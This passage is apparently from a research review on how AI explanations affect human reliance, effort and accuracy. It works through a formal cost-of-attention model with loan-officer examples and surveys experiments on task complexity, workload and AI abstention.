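As ξ rises, the two beliefs that follow a reassuring explanation cross their thresholds, one after the other. The officer then accepts those predictions without studying the file. According to the theorem on reliance, accuracy and underreliance now rise while overreliance falls, and all three change faster after the second crossing.

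According to the theorem on cost, after both crossings a better explanation raises the cost if θ is 0.5 or less. If θ is higher, the cost either keeps falling or rises for a while and then falls.

The table continues the example with μ = 0.6, θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4. Overreliance here is the share of *all* decisions in which the officer accepts a wrong prediction, and underreliance is the share in which they reject a correct one.

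| ξ | Accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance | Entropy removed by studying | Cost (λ × entropy removed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no explanation) | 0.924 | 0.060 | 0.016 | 0.279 | 0.111 |
| 0.7 | 0.924 | 0.060 | 0.016 | 0.252 | 0.101 |
| 0.9 | 0.937 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.200 | 0.080 |
| 1.0 | 0.962 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.202 | 0.081 |

Raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.7 saves the officer about a tenth of the work and changes nothing else. The first crossing comes at ξ = 0.78 and the second just before 0.90. At ξ = 0.9 the officer accepts both kinds of prediction that come with a reassuring explanation, and accuracy is the sum of three parts:

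0.295 × 0.966 + 0.205 × 0.927 + 0.500 × 0.924 = 0.937

The first two parts come from predictions that the officer accepts at once, and the third comes from files that the officer studies. The AI is wrong in a quarter of cases, and the officer accepts 24% of these errors when there is no explanation and 18% when ξ = 0.9. Underreliance rises only very slightly.

An officer with no AI would also be right 92.4% of the time, with an effort of 0.162. An unexplained AI therefore saves this officer almost a third of the effort but does not improve accuracy. The AI alone is right 75% of the time. The officer and the AI together outperform either one alone only when ξ exceeds 0.78.

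Overreliance and underreliance become equal when the explanation is perfect, and a corollary gives the size of each as (1 − θ)/(2e^(1/λ) + 2). This is the AI's error rate multiplied by the officer's error rate when working alone, or 0.25 × 0.076 = 0.019 in the example. All the remaining overreliance is coincidence, because the officer ignores the bad AI, studies the file, and sometimes makes the same mistake as the AI.

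The remaining underreliance is also less of a fault than it sounds. In these cases, the officer rightly ignored a coin toss and studied the file, but got the answer wrong while the coin happened to be right.

### Why effort can rise when attention is scarce

Another example is an officer in a hurry, for whom attention takes more effort (λ = 1). The officer has no initial view about the applicant (μ = 0.5) and thinks the AI is more likely to be bad than good (θ = 0.4).

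| | Accuracy | Overreliance | Underreliance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (ξ = 0.5) | 0.731 | 0.251 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Perfect explanation (ξ = 1) | 0.839 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.067 |

Accuracy improves by almost 11 percentage points, but the mental effort more than doubles. Without an explanation, a prediction of "will repay" raises the officer's belief from 0.5 to 0.7, which is so close to the upper threshold of 0.731 that they barely look at the file. A prediction of "will not repay" has the same effect in the other direction.

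In 40% of cases, a perfect explanation shows that the prediction is reliable, and the officer's effort falls from 0.029 to zero. In the other 60%, it shows that the prediction was no better than a coin toss. The officer's belief then falls back to 0.5, which removes a reason to study the file less, and effort rises to 0.111. Average effort with the explanation is therefore 0.6 × 0.111 = 0.067, compared with 0.029 without it.

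With more time, the result is the opposite. If λ is 0.4 and everything else stays the same, a perfect explanation lowers the cost from 0.137 to 0.102. The unhurried officer would have studied the file carefully anyway, so each reassuring explanation saves a lot of work. The two effects cancel out when λ is about 0.69.

A further theorem generalises this pattern. When λ is close enough to the highest value that the theorems cover, some level of explanation always makes the officer work harder than no explanation would. The abstract of *Beyond the Black Box* says that this happens when a person is pressed for time on a complex task and doubts the AI. The part about doubt needs some care, as the hurried officer's costs show for different values of θ:

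| θ | AI's accuracy | Cost without explanation | Cost with perfect explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.091 | 0.089 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| 0.6 | 80% | 0 | 0.044 |

An officer with strong doubts (θ = 0.2) would have studied the file anyway, so the explanation slightly reduces the work. An officer with few doubts (θ = 0.6) accepts every unexplained prediction without thinking, so the explanation can only add work, though the main theorems don't cover this case. Effort therefore rises when an unexplained prediction would have led the officer to skip studying the file, or nearly skip it. Doubt matters because it makes worrying explanations more common.

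The extra effort is also worthwhile by the officer's own measure, which is accuracy minus a penalty for effort. In the hurried case this rises from 0.702 to 0.772, and a proof in the paper's supplement shows that it never falls as ξ increases. But the model covers one decision at a time. If effort on the first file leaves an officer tired for the fortieth, the extra effort might not be worthwhile over a whole day.

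### What if people misjudge the explanation?

The officer in the model knows exactly how informative an explanation is, but real people often weigh AI advice wrongly. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) cites evidence that radiologists give AI predictions too little weight, and that people gain little from AI because they overestimate their own accuracy. An officer with these biases would study more files than the model predicts and would need a stronger explanation to stop.

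The opposite mistake, trusting uninformative explanations, does more damage. Suppose the officer with μ = 0.6, θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4 believes that ξ is 0.9 when the explanations are noise. Half of the explanations look reassuring, and the officer accepts those predictions without studying the file, although only 75% of them are right. By the model's formulas, accuracy falls from 0.924 to 0.840, and the officer accepts 55% of the AI's errors, up from 24% without an explanation.

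Buçinca and colleagues worried about this case, in which people take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, whatever the explanation contains. The result that explanations never reduce accuracy therefore depends on people interpreting them correctly.

### What if explanations do more than rate the AI?

In the model, the officer learns from an explanation only whether the AI is good. Boyacı and colleagues illustrate this with Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, where a sound path to an exit indicates a good AI and a broken path indicates a bad AI, which may still have chosen the correct exit. But in the actual experiments, broken paths appeared only with wrong answers, so they also revealed that the answer was wrong, which the model doesn't allow.

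Explanations could also make the task itself easier to think about, which would lower λ in the model. Suppose an explanation reveals nothing about the AI's quality but lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example with μ = 0.6. Accuracy would then rise from 0.924 to 0.966. Total effort would also rise slightly, from 0.111 to 0.119, because the officer would study more when studying is easier. Both changes would be the reverse of the theorem's result for a weak explanation.

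Explanations may also change how people think about their own thinking, an effect that *Knowing (Not) to Know* examines and the model leaves out. For instance, an officer who sees that the AI relies on facts they overlooked might become less sure of their own judgement and study the file more.

In another version of the model, a reassuring explanation is a weaker sign that the AI is right. A good AI is wrong 10% of the time when its explanation is reassuring and never wrong when its explanation is worrying. Making the AI more explainable then also makes its predictions less accurate, as might happen if a bank had to simplify its AI to make it explainable. In this version, some levels of explanation increase everyone's effort, not just the effort of people in a hurry.

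Models that treat explanations differently can also predict the opposite effect on effort. In an extension of the model in *Attribution and Persuasion*, making the AI uninterpretable can increase effort, because further information then seems more valuable to the person deciding.

### What if reading takes effort?

The main model also assumes that reading an explanation takes no effort, which is implausible for a chart with twelve bars. The researchers therefore add a parameter, λₑ, for the effort of reading per unit of entropy that the explanation removes. The officer then chooses to consult the explanation only if λₑ is low enough.

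With μ = 0.6, θ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the officer reads an explanation with ξ = 0.9 as long as λₑ is below about 0.38, which is almost the effort of studying the file. The hurried officer, for whom λ = 1, is much harder to persuade. They read even a perfect explanation, which would raise their accuracy from 73% to 84%, only if λₑ is below about 0.36, little more than a third of the effort of studying the file.

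If reading and studying take the same effort, reading never makes the officer better off, because the officer can always become just as certain, with no more effort, by going straight to the file. The published proof of this point wrongly states that λ must be below 1, but this simpler argument supports the same conclusion.

People may not make this choice well. In the loan experiments in *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants undervalued explanations even when they would have improved participants' accuracy.

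Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that making explanations easier to read does not always help. When advice is easy to interpret, people may use it and stop looking for further information that would have helped the decision more.

### What if there are more than two possibilities?

In the same paper, Chen and colleagues prove that when the world has only two possible states, such as "will repay" and "will not repay", no advice, including an explanation, can reduce the quality of an ideal reasoner's decisions. This holds whatever choices are available and whatever they are worth, and for entropy and many other measures of attention cost. With three states, advice can make an ideal reasoner's decisions worse.

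In one example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient who may be in one of three conditions. Not treating is always worth 0.

| Condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | 3 |

Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run tests, which cost 0.244 and lead to decisions worth 0.364 on average. An AI then identifies every severe case perfectly. The doctor treats those patients and stops testing the others, because treating them is no longer worthwhile on average. The decisions are now worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, about 18% less than before, because low-risk patients who would have benefited no longer get treatment.

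The doctor is still better off overall, since the value after subtracting mental effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300, but the patients bear the loss from worse decisions. The AI's information was correct and the doctor used it correctly, so advice can make decisions worse even without bias or misplaced trust. A bank that distinguishes between borrowers who repay on time, repay late and default also has three states, so the guarantee would not cover its loan officers.

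### Which predictions could an experiment refute?

Like the cost-benefit framework, this model would become circular if researchers chose λ to fit the results. But they can estimate it beforehand. When two answers are equally likely, a person working alone should be right with probability q, so:

λ = 1 / ln(accuracy alone / error rate alone)

Someone who is right 73% of the time has a λ of 1, and someone who is right 92.4% of the time has a λ of 0.4. An experimenter could then simulate the model's AI by making its prediction correct by design in 40% of cases and a coin toss in the rest, with a label showing which kind each prediction is. The experimenter would tell participants this in advance.

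For this AI, which is right 70% of the time, the model predicts that people who get fewer than about 81% of answers right alone will work harder when they see the label, and that people who do better will work less. If the label reduced effort in both groups, or raised it in both, the model would be wrong about why effort changes.

The model also predicts when people will put in effort. Someone with a λ of 1 should make no effort after a reassuring label, and almost four times as much after a worrying label as with no label. Response times for individual decisions could show this even if the average response time hardly changed. If people slowed down to check reassuring predictions, that would contradict the model.

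The model can also be tested with an AI that gives no explanations. If people are clearly more accurate than the AI and keep studying the task after seeing either of its predictions, its advice should save them effort but not help them get more answers right. If the advice did make them more accurate, they would be studying until they were more certain than the model predicts.

The prediction about weak explanations is harder to test. At ξ = 0.7 in the example with μ = 0.6, effort falls by only about a tenth and reliance stays the same, so a small experiment that found no effect would prove little. But a clear rise in overreliance would count against the model, because it would suggest that people infer more from weak explanations than they should.

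The model also predicts that no explanation can reduce both overreliance and underreliance at once. If an experiment found one that did, the model's most likely error would be its assumption that explanations reveal only the quality of the AI.

If one of the model's predictions fails, people may have updated their beliefs wrongly or chosen the wrong amount of effort. Researchers could tell which by asking participants how likely each answer is to be correct, just after they see the AI's prediction and explanation and before they start the task. The question might also make participants think harder, so a comparison group should do the task without it.

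## How does task complexity change what explanations do?

Researchers use "complexity" or "difficulty" for several different problems, and an explanation may help with one but not another. A loan file can be hard to decide because it contains forty facts, or because it contains five that conflict. An easy file also becomes harder when the loan officer is rushed and interrupted. A chart that saves searching helps with the long file, but not with the short one, where the officer has already seen every fact and still doesn't know which way to decide.

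### Complexity, difficulty and workload

Robert Wood, an early theorist of task complexity, distinguished three kinds of objective complexity. *Component complexity* is the number of distinct cues a person must process, *coordinative complexity* is the number of steps, and *dynamic complexity* is how much the cues or steps change during the task.

Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2023), in *A Missing Piece in the Puzzle*, used this scheme to score the tasks in 127 articles on human-AI decisions. They call fewer than five cues low complexity, five to nine medium and more than nine high, based on Miller's estimate of working memory capacity. Most tasks had low or medium component complexity. The researchers cite only three studies that accounted for complexity in their design. In one, teams of people and AI did worse as the number of features grew, and in another, people with more features to read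 found it harder to spot the AI's errors. The third found no effect on performance, which its researchers attributed to learning during the task.

Even the top category is modest compared with real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) notes that healthcare datasets can have hundreds of variables.

Salimzadeh and colleagues also count explanations as cues. By their rules, a loan application with eleven facts and an AI prediction has a component complexity of 12, and a counterfactual explanation raises it to 14. This is a sensible count of what a loan officer has to read, but it means adding an explanation makes a task more complex by definition. To find out whether explanations work better in complex tasks, researchers have to count the cues before adding the explanation.

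Researchers measure felt difficulty with ratings, or infer it from brain activity or from how much people disagree about the answer. An experiment by Parkes, which Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) cite in *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, shows why researchers need to measure felt difficulty separately from complexity. In it, 65 novices and 65 experienced practitioners used a decision aid to work on two insolvency cases, one more complex than the other. The more complex case felt harder, experienced people found the cases easier, and people relied more on the aid when a case felt harder. Once Parkes accounted for felt difficulty, neither complexity nor expertise had a detectable effect of its own on reliance.

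Zhang and colleagues conclude from Parkes's study that reliance rises with perceived difficulty, not with objective complexity. That is correct, but complexity still matters because it makes cases feel harder. Parkes measured perceived difficulty and did not assign it at random, so something else, such as low confidence, could have raised both the difficulty ratings and the reliance.

Workload can also come from outside the decision, such as from a second task or a time limit. Either one reduces the attention the officer can give the loan file without changing the file.

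### Planning trips with 4, 8 or 12 features

The 2023 review contains no experiment, but the same three researchers report one in *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju, 2024). They asked 258 people to choose the route that would take the least time and money. Each person planned three trips, with 4, 8 or 12 features to consider, such as traffic and weather. In half of the conditions, the trips started immediately and people saw exact values for every feature. In the other half, the trips were two weeks away and people saw ranges and probabilities.

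Participants chose a route, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right about two of the three trips in every condition. Salimzadeh (2024), in *Living in the Age of AI*, gives the results by number of features:

| | 4 features | 8 features | 12 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 79% | 58% | 61% |
| Agreement with the AI | 62% | 54% | 55% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 18% | 26% | 34% |
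| Adopted the AI's right answer after a wrong one | 22% | 33% | 43% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 64% | 34% | 38% |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the one in agreement. The researchers conclude that people rely on AI more, and less appropriately, in complex tasks. Whether they rely on it more depends on the measure. People with complex trips switched to the AI's answer more often when they initially disagreed with it, but they did not agree with it more often overall. Trust did not change with complexity either.

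The last two rows of the table are hard to reconcile with the row above them. With 8 features, people seem to have given up 66% of their right answers for a wrong suggestion, but only 33% of their wrong answers for a right one. Yet they switched in only 26% of disagreements, which is lower than both. This is probably because people who never faced a given situation were scored as zero. Each person saw only one wrong suggestion, and anyone whose first answer was also wrong had no right answer to keep. If so, the last row falls partly because complex trips are harder to plan, regardless of how people use the advice.

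The drop in accuracy is clearer. People given simple trips were more accurate than the AI, which was right 67% of the time. People given 8 or 12 features would have been more accurate if they had accepted every AI suggestion.

Uncertainty had a similar effect. Accuracy was 72% for immediate trips and 60% for later ones, and people switched to the AI's answer more often when planning later trips. For trips with 12 features, however, people who had first disagreed with the AI ended up more accurate if they were planning later trips than if they were planning immediate ones. Salimzadeh interprets this as more appropriate reliance, because accuracy came close to the AI's. But accuracy would also approach the AI's if people accepted all its suggestions.

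Everyone in this experiment saw visual and written explanations of the advice, so the experiment cannot show whether complexity changes the effect of explanations. These explanations were not enough to prevent mistakes in complex trips. People typically made their final choice within about twenty seconds of seeing the advice, without exploring other routes.

### When more than one answer looks right

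A task can be difficult without being complex. Medical images of the same size and type take about the same effort to view, but some show an obvious tumour and others are ambiguous. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) call this *decision difficulty* and test how it changes the effect of explanations.

Two hundred participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer, and 97 of them also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced its suggestion. The analysis covered 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong. Each participant judged five of these with the AI's help, mixed in with 14 others on which the AI was right.

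To measure difficulty, the researchers used the answers people gave without AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most common answer − 0.2) / 0.8

Difficulty is 0 if everyone agrees on an answer and 1 if people guess at random among the five professions, so that 20% choose each. The biographies ranged from 0.10, where 92% agreed, to 0.66, where 47% did. A biography counts as easy if most people agree on an answer, even a wrong one.

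People accepted more of the AI's errors as difficulty rose, and this increase was steeper with explanations (p = 0.039 for the interaction). The published estimates give the odds of accepting an error without an explanation, relative to the odds with one:

ln(odds ratio) = ln 2.99 + difficulty × ln 0.11

At a difficulty of 0.10, the odds of accepting an AI error were about 2.4 times as high without explanations as with them. The odds were the same for both groups at a difficulty of about 0.50. At 0.66, they were about 1.4 times as high with explanations, though the researchers say only that explanations might increase overreliance on the hardest decisions.

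This is the most direct evidence that difficulty can weaken the benefit of explanations, but it is fragile. The same interaction was not significant for accuracy (p = 0.118). When the researchers grouped the biographies as easy, medium or hard and used decisions without AI as a baseline, they found no significant difference between the two explanation conditions in any group. Most of the biographies had difficulty scores between 0.4 and 0.5, so the results for the easiest and hardest biographies depend on very few texts. The statistical model also accounted for differences between people but not between biographies, so an unusually revealing highlight in one easy text could have had a large influence.

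The AI misled some people even on easy decisions, where the researchers had expected explanations to make no difference because people could answer for themselves. The highlights may have helped because readers who already knew the answer could see that the AI had focused on the wrong words.

### Measuring workload before the advice arrives

In the EEG study, Zhang and colleagues varied difficulty within one kind of task and recorded brain activity. They analysed data from 34 of the 45 people they recruited, excluding those who left more than ten responses incomplete. Participants had six seconds to identify the object in a noisy image, choosing from four options. They then saw the AI's answer and had six seconds to decide again. In one session, the AI's answer came with a heatmap showing the areas that had influenced it, and in the other it came alone.

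Each person saw 240 images, divided equally into easy, medium and hard. The AI was right on 80% of the images at each level. The workload measure combined two brain rhythms:

workload = theta power at the front of the head / alpha power towards the back

Theta activity tends to rise with mental demand and alpha activity tends to fall, so a higher theta-to-alpha ratio suggests a higher mental workload. For each participant, a clustering algorithm sorted the images into high and low workload. Its sorting matched the researchers' labels for 79% of the easy and hard images.

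When workload was high, the odds of rejecting a wrong suggestion were about a tenth of the odds when it was low (odds ratio 0.10, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.21). For example, someone who rejected 80% of wrong suggestions under low workload would reject about 29% under high workload. People were not significantly better or worse at adopting correct suggestions (p = 0.22). People and AI together did better than either alone when workload was low, but worse than the AI alone when it was high.

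Part of the tenfold drop comes from the scoring. When a person's first answer was wrong, the scoring counted a switch to the AI's different wrong answer as overreliance, but left the case out if the person kept their own answer. Images that people often get wrong at first therefore add more to the count of overreliance than to the count of correct rejections. This probably explains no more than a factor of three, because even if people were guessing on hard images, about a third of the guesses that differed from the AI's wrong answer would be right. At least a threefold drop would remain.

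Heatmaps had no significant effect on reliance, whether workload was high or low. The estimate for the interaction between heatmaps and workload was imprecise (odds ratio 0.49, interval 0.16 to 1.37), so the study could have missed a moderate one. The paper also reports identical statistics for the effect of heatmaps on rejecting wrong suggestions and on adopting right ones, which suggests a copying error in one of them. Still, there is good reason to expect heatmaps to do little against overreliance, because a heatmap can look sensible even when the prediction is wrong. When an AI mistakes a cat for a dog, for example, the heatmap may well highlight the animal's face.

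The researchers measured workload during the first decision, before people saw the AI's answer or a heatmap. These measurements are therefore a reasonable guide to how demanding the image was, but they cannot show whether heatmaps changed the workload.

In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested this with 11 experienced air traffic controllers and 10 students. An algorithm proposed ways to keep aircraft apart, and EEG readings indicated lower workload when a heatmap accompanied the solution. But this was a different kind of heatmap because it showed which other flight paths would be safe, giving controllers information about the problem as well as the algorithm.

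### Too many tasks or too little time

In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) studied what happens when an AI-assisted task competes with others. Thirty people controlled simulated drones while doing several tasks at once, with explainable AI supporting one of them. The explanations gave only basic perceptual information. Everyone worked at low, medium and high workload, and the AI-assisted task had high priority in some rounds and low priority in others.

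Higher workload made people worse at the AI-assisted task and more reliant on the AI, especially when the task had low priority. They also checked fewer of the AI's alerts, even though many were false alarms. Alami and colleagues describe the greater reliance as proper offloading. Leaving a low-priority task to the AI can make sense when other tasks matter more, but it is riskier when people stop checking a system that often raises false alarms.

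Only priority significantly affected how much people used the explanations. For a loan officer, this might mean reading the chart for a large business loan and ignoring it for a small overdraft, however busy the day is. Explanations were always available, so the experiment does not show whether they changed the effect of workload on reliance.

In *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, a 2024 dissertation based on a case study and two experiments, Alami reports that training reduced blind reliance on AI recommendations. Real-time training based on explanations could work as well as traditional guided training.

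Time limits have less predictable effects. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people solved logic puzzles with different kinds of AI assistance, and time pressure made some kinds more beneficial than others. People who tended to overrely on AI also used the assistance differently from those who did not. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) combined time limits and financial incentives with explanations while people tried to spot spam reviews. Some combinations improved people's use of the AI's advice, and others worsened it.

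### Why do the results disagree?

The maze experiments belong in the same comparison, because larger mazes made highlighted paths more useful, while harder biographies made highlighted words less useful.

| Task | What made it harder | Effect on load | Effect on reliance | Interaction with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency cases | A more complex case | Felt difficulty rose | Rose with felt difficulty | Not tested |
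| Trip planning | More features, or uncertain values | Not measured | More switching to the AI, but no more agreement overall | Not tested, as everyone had explanations |
| Mazes | A larger maze | Not measured by ratings or EEG | Overreliance rose without explanations | Clear benefit only in hard mazes |
| Biographies | Several plausible answers | Not measured | Overreliance rose | Benefit in easy cases disappeared in hard ones |
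| Noisy images | Images that were harder to recognise | EEG workload was usually higher | Overreliance rose | None detected |
| Drone control | More workload, lower priority | Set by the researchers | Reliance rose and checking fell | Use of explanations depended on priority only |

The maze and biography results most likely conflict because the two tasks are hard in different ways. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but anyone can see whether a highlighted path goes through a wall. With an ambiguous biography, the reader can see which words the AI used and still not know whether "professor" or "physician" is right. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer.

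The cost-benefit framework gives the same result. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and an officer who studies an ambiguous loan file and its chart would be right only 70% of the time. Replacing the AI's answer with the officer's would lower accuracy, however easy the chart was to read. More facts can therefore make an explanation more useful if it points to something the officer can check, but more ambiguity makes it less useful.

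This account still needs a direct test. The maze and biography experiments differed in the type of explanation as well as the type of difficulty, and neither varied both complexity and ambiguity. People could also solve easy mazes so reliably that explanations probably had little overreliance to reduce, whereas the AI misled people even on easy biographies.

In the maze, trip and image experiments, the researchers kept the AI's accuracy the same at every level of difficulty. As the tasks got harder and people became less accurate, the AI became the better decision-maker, so it was reasonable for people to follow it more. On the high-workload images, accepting every AI answer would have given about 80% accuracy, more than people achieved by choosing when to accept. Their overreliance came from being unable to tell which suggestions to reject, so it does not show that they should have followed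 the AI less overall.

Outside the laboratory, an AI may also become less accurate as cases get harder. If a bank's model is right on 90% of ordinary files and 60% of unusual ones, an officer who relies on it more for unusual files does so where it is least accurate. An explanation of which facts drove the prediction may not reveal this drop in accuracy, but a good display of the model's uncertainty might. In *Evaluating the Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Model Reliance* (2024), people forecasting college admissions adjusted their reliance to both the model's uncertainty and the difficulty of the task. Displays that expressed uncertainty in ranked categories were more likely to help them adjust it appropriately.

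## Does cognitive load explain how explanations change reliance?

An explanation can lower a loan officer's cognitive load and also change how many predictions the officer accepts, without the first change causing the second. For example, a chart might save the officer some searching and, separately, make the model look competent. To show that load is a mediator, researchers need evidence for three things:

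1. Explanations change load.
2. Load changes reliance.
3. No hidden factor drives both load and reliance.

Random assignment deals with the first requirement. If researchers randomly choose which officers see the chart, a clear difference in average load between the groups must come from the chart. But they don't randomly assign load itself, so new officers may still feel more load and accept more errors, both because they know less about lending.

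This example with invented numbers shows how badly that can mislead:

| Officer | Explanation | Load (1 to 7) | Wrong predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | No | 5 | 50% |
| New | Yes | 4 | 50% |
| Experienced | No | 3 | 30% |
| Experienced | Yes | 2 | 30% |

The explanation lowers load by one point and has no effect on reliance. But among officers with the same screen, overreliance is 20 percentage points higher when load is two points higher, so the mediation equations give b = 0.10. The estimated indirect effect is −1 × 0.10, a fall of 10 percentage points, and the estimated direct effect is a rise of 10 percentage points. A researcher would report two opposing effects that cancel out, although neither exists. Adding experience to the equation would correct the estimates in this example, but researchers can only adjust for factors they have measured.

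Another problem is that most experimenters ask about load after the task, when people have already accepted or rejected the predictions, so their reliance can affect their load ratings. An officer who clicked "refuse" at once did little work and may report a low load, while one who spent ten minutes overruling the model may report a high one. Measuring load before the AI's answer appears, as in Zhang and colleagues' EEG experiment, avoids this problem but misses any effect of the explanation.

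### Why the sign depends on the measure

Findings seem to conflict on whether load raises or lowers overreliance. In the EEG experiment, people rejected far fewer wrong suggestions when their workload was high. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with meals, people who found the task more difficult caught more of the AI's errors. Both results make sense if one measure reflected the demands of the task and the other reflected the effort people put in. High demand makes checking harder, which pushes people to accept the AI's answer, while high effort may mean that they are checking it.

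An explanation can move demand and effort in opposite directions. In the invented hard maze from the cost-benefit framework, a highlighted path lowers the demand of finding a reliable answer from 30 units to 8. But it raises the person's effort from 0 to 8, because they check the AI's answer instead of accepting it.

| What researchers measure | Effect of the explanation (a) | Relationship with overreliance (b) | Indirect effect (a × b) |
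|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Falls | Positive | Less overreliance |
| Effort | Rises | Negative | Less overreliance |

Measuring demand would give opposite signs for both arrows from measuring effort, and both results would be correct. Averaging the two ratings might show no mediation. The plus sign between load and overreliance in the conceptual model therefore makes sense only if "load" means demand.

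*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants in total. It concludes that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that user engagement is "the most feasible and impactful point of intervention". It cites evidence that people who put more effort into verification are less complacent about bad advice. Earlier reviews had identified cognitive overload as a main reason why people fail to verify automated advice. The same distinction between demand and effort makes these findings compatible, since overload concerns the demands on people rather than the effort they put into verification.

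There is a strong case that engagement matters, because people can hardly catch an error they never look for. But checking is so close to the outcome it is supposed to explain that this conclusion is less informative than it sounds, and designers still need to know what makes people check. The review warns that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too demanding or too simple, so making an explanation easier to read may not be enough. Better evidence comes from experiments that try to raise engagement without changing the explanation. For example, Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions, which reduced overreliance but apparently also led people to reject some good advice.

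### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test of cognitive load as a mediator, but it varied whether an AI abstains from giving advice, not whether it explains its advice. The analysis covered 455 of the 600 people recruited. Each person made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had two good options, and the rest were clearly worse. Participants chose an option, read the AI's advice with its reasons, and could then change their choice.

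In one group, the AI advised on every decision. In the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of the first six. The researchers told this group that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but they picked the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good answer that the participant had not chosen, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to it. Afterwards, participants answered three questions about their mental burden on a five-point scale.

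The results depended on how participants saw their own financial skills. The researchers classed the 115 people with the highest self-ratings as experts.

| | AI always advises | AI sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Burden, self-rated experts | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Burden, everyone else | 2.81 | 2.81 |
| Advice accepted, self-rated experts | 38% | 53% |
| Advice accepted, everyone else | 73% | 68% |

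Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that confident people find it tiring to keep reconciling the AI's advice with their own judgement, so they benefit when the AI stays silent. Their analysis is a *moderated mediation*, in which self-rated expertise changes how much abstention affects burden. The main estimates were:

- Abstention reduced burden by 0.518 points more among experts than among others (95% interval 0.069 to 0.966).
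- Each extra point of burden lowered the log-odds of accepting advice by 0.221 (0.026 to 0.416), which divides the odds by about 1.25.

Abstention changed burden by +0.017 points among non-experts, so the indirect effect for experts, in log-odds, is:

(0.017 − 0.518) × (−0.221) = 0.111

This amounts to an increase in acceptance of about 2.3 percentage points (0.3 to 6.2). For everyone else, the indirect effect was about zero.

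The path through cognitive burden explains only 2.3 of the 15.1 points by which acceptance rose among experts, so the abstract's claim that burden accounts for the difference between experts and others is too strong. The estimated direct effect of abstention was close to zero (0.004), but the model assumes that this effect is the same in both groups. Acceptance rose among the 115 experts but fell by 5.3 points among the 340 others, and the weighted average of these changes is almost zero. The estimate could therefore hide a large positive direct effect among experts.

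The researchers measured burden after the decisions, so accepting advice may have affected it. They acknowledge this and call their evidence "consistent with" relief from burden. The groups also differed in how often the AI disagreed with participants. In the first six decisions, it disagreed about three times when it always advised, compared with once when it sometimes abstained. Disagreement could itself be tiring or annoying. Among experts whose AI always advised, those who met more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, but this group had only 55 people.

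Higher burden was associated with less acceptance in this experiment, the reverse of what the conceptual model predicts for demand, possibly because the screen already showed the participant's first choice and leaving it alone was easiest. Burden may push people towards whichever option takes the least work. Someone with a confident first answer would then keep it, while accepting the AI's answer would be easier for someone who doesn't have one yet. A loan officer who sees the file and the prediction together may be closer to the second case.

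The AI never gave bad advice in this experiment, so the results concern underreliance and cannot show whether burden leads people to accept errors. The experiment is evidence that a design choice can change burden and acceptance together, but it doesn't test whether explanations do this, because both groups received explanations whenever the AI gave advice.

### Confidence, trust, responsibility and intuition

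Explanations may also affect reliance by changing how people judge their own ability. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which professionals chose whether to make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, without seeing the AI's prediction. A random half of them first saw global explanations, which were charts showing how the AI generally uses each feature.

Participants knew that they would have to make every prediction themselves, even those they had delegated, although the delegated ones would not count towards their bonus. Delegating therefore saved them no work, which makes the experiments a useful comparison because any effect of explanations on delegation must have come from something other than a wish to avoid the task.

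In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted the listing prices of four flats, and a prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the actual price.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to be correct | 54% | 44% |
| Actually correct | 11% | 14% |
| Flats delegated to the AI | 41% | 54% |

The explanations made the agents less overconfident, and they delegated more, but their estimates of the AI's accuracy did not change significantly. The agents also became better at choosing which flats to keep, since their average error on those flats was 39% lower. There was no such improvement for flats whose details they had not seen before choosing, which suggests they had not simply learned to predict prices better.

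In the second experiment, 152 people who worked in finance or insurance judged loans. Explanations increased delegation from 53.5% to 59.1% of cases and overall accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%. Confidence fell by 6.5 points on loans that people usually misjudged and by 3.6 points on those they usually got right. The drop occurred mainly among people who felt that the AI's reasoning differed from their own. For example, a loan officer who sees that the model gives a lot of weight to whether an applicant is a new client may start to doubt their own judgement of new clients.

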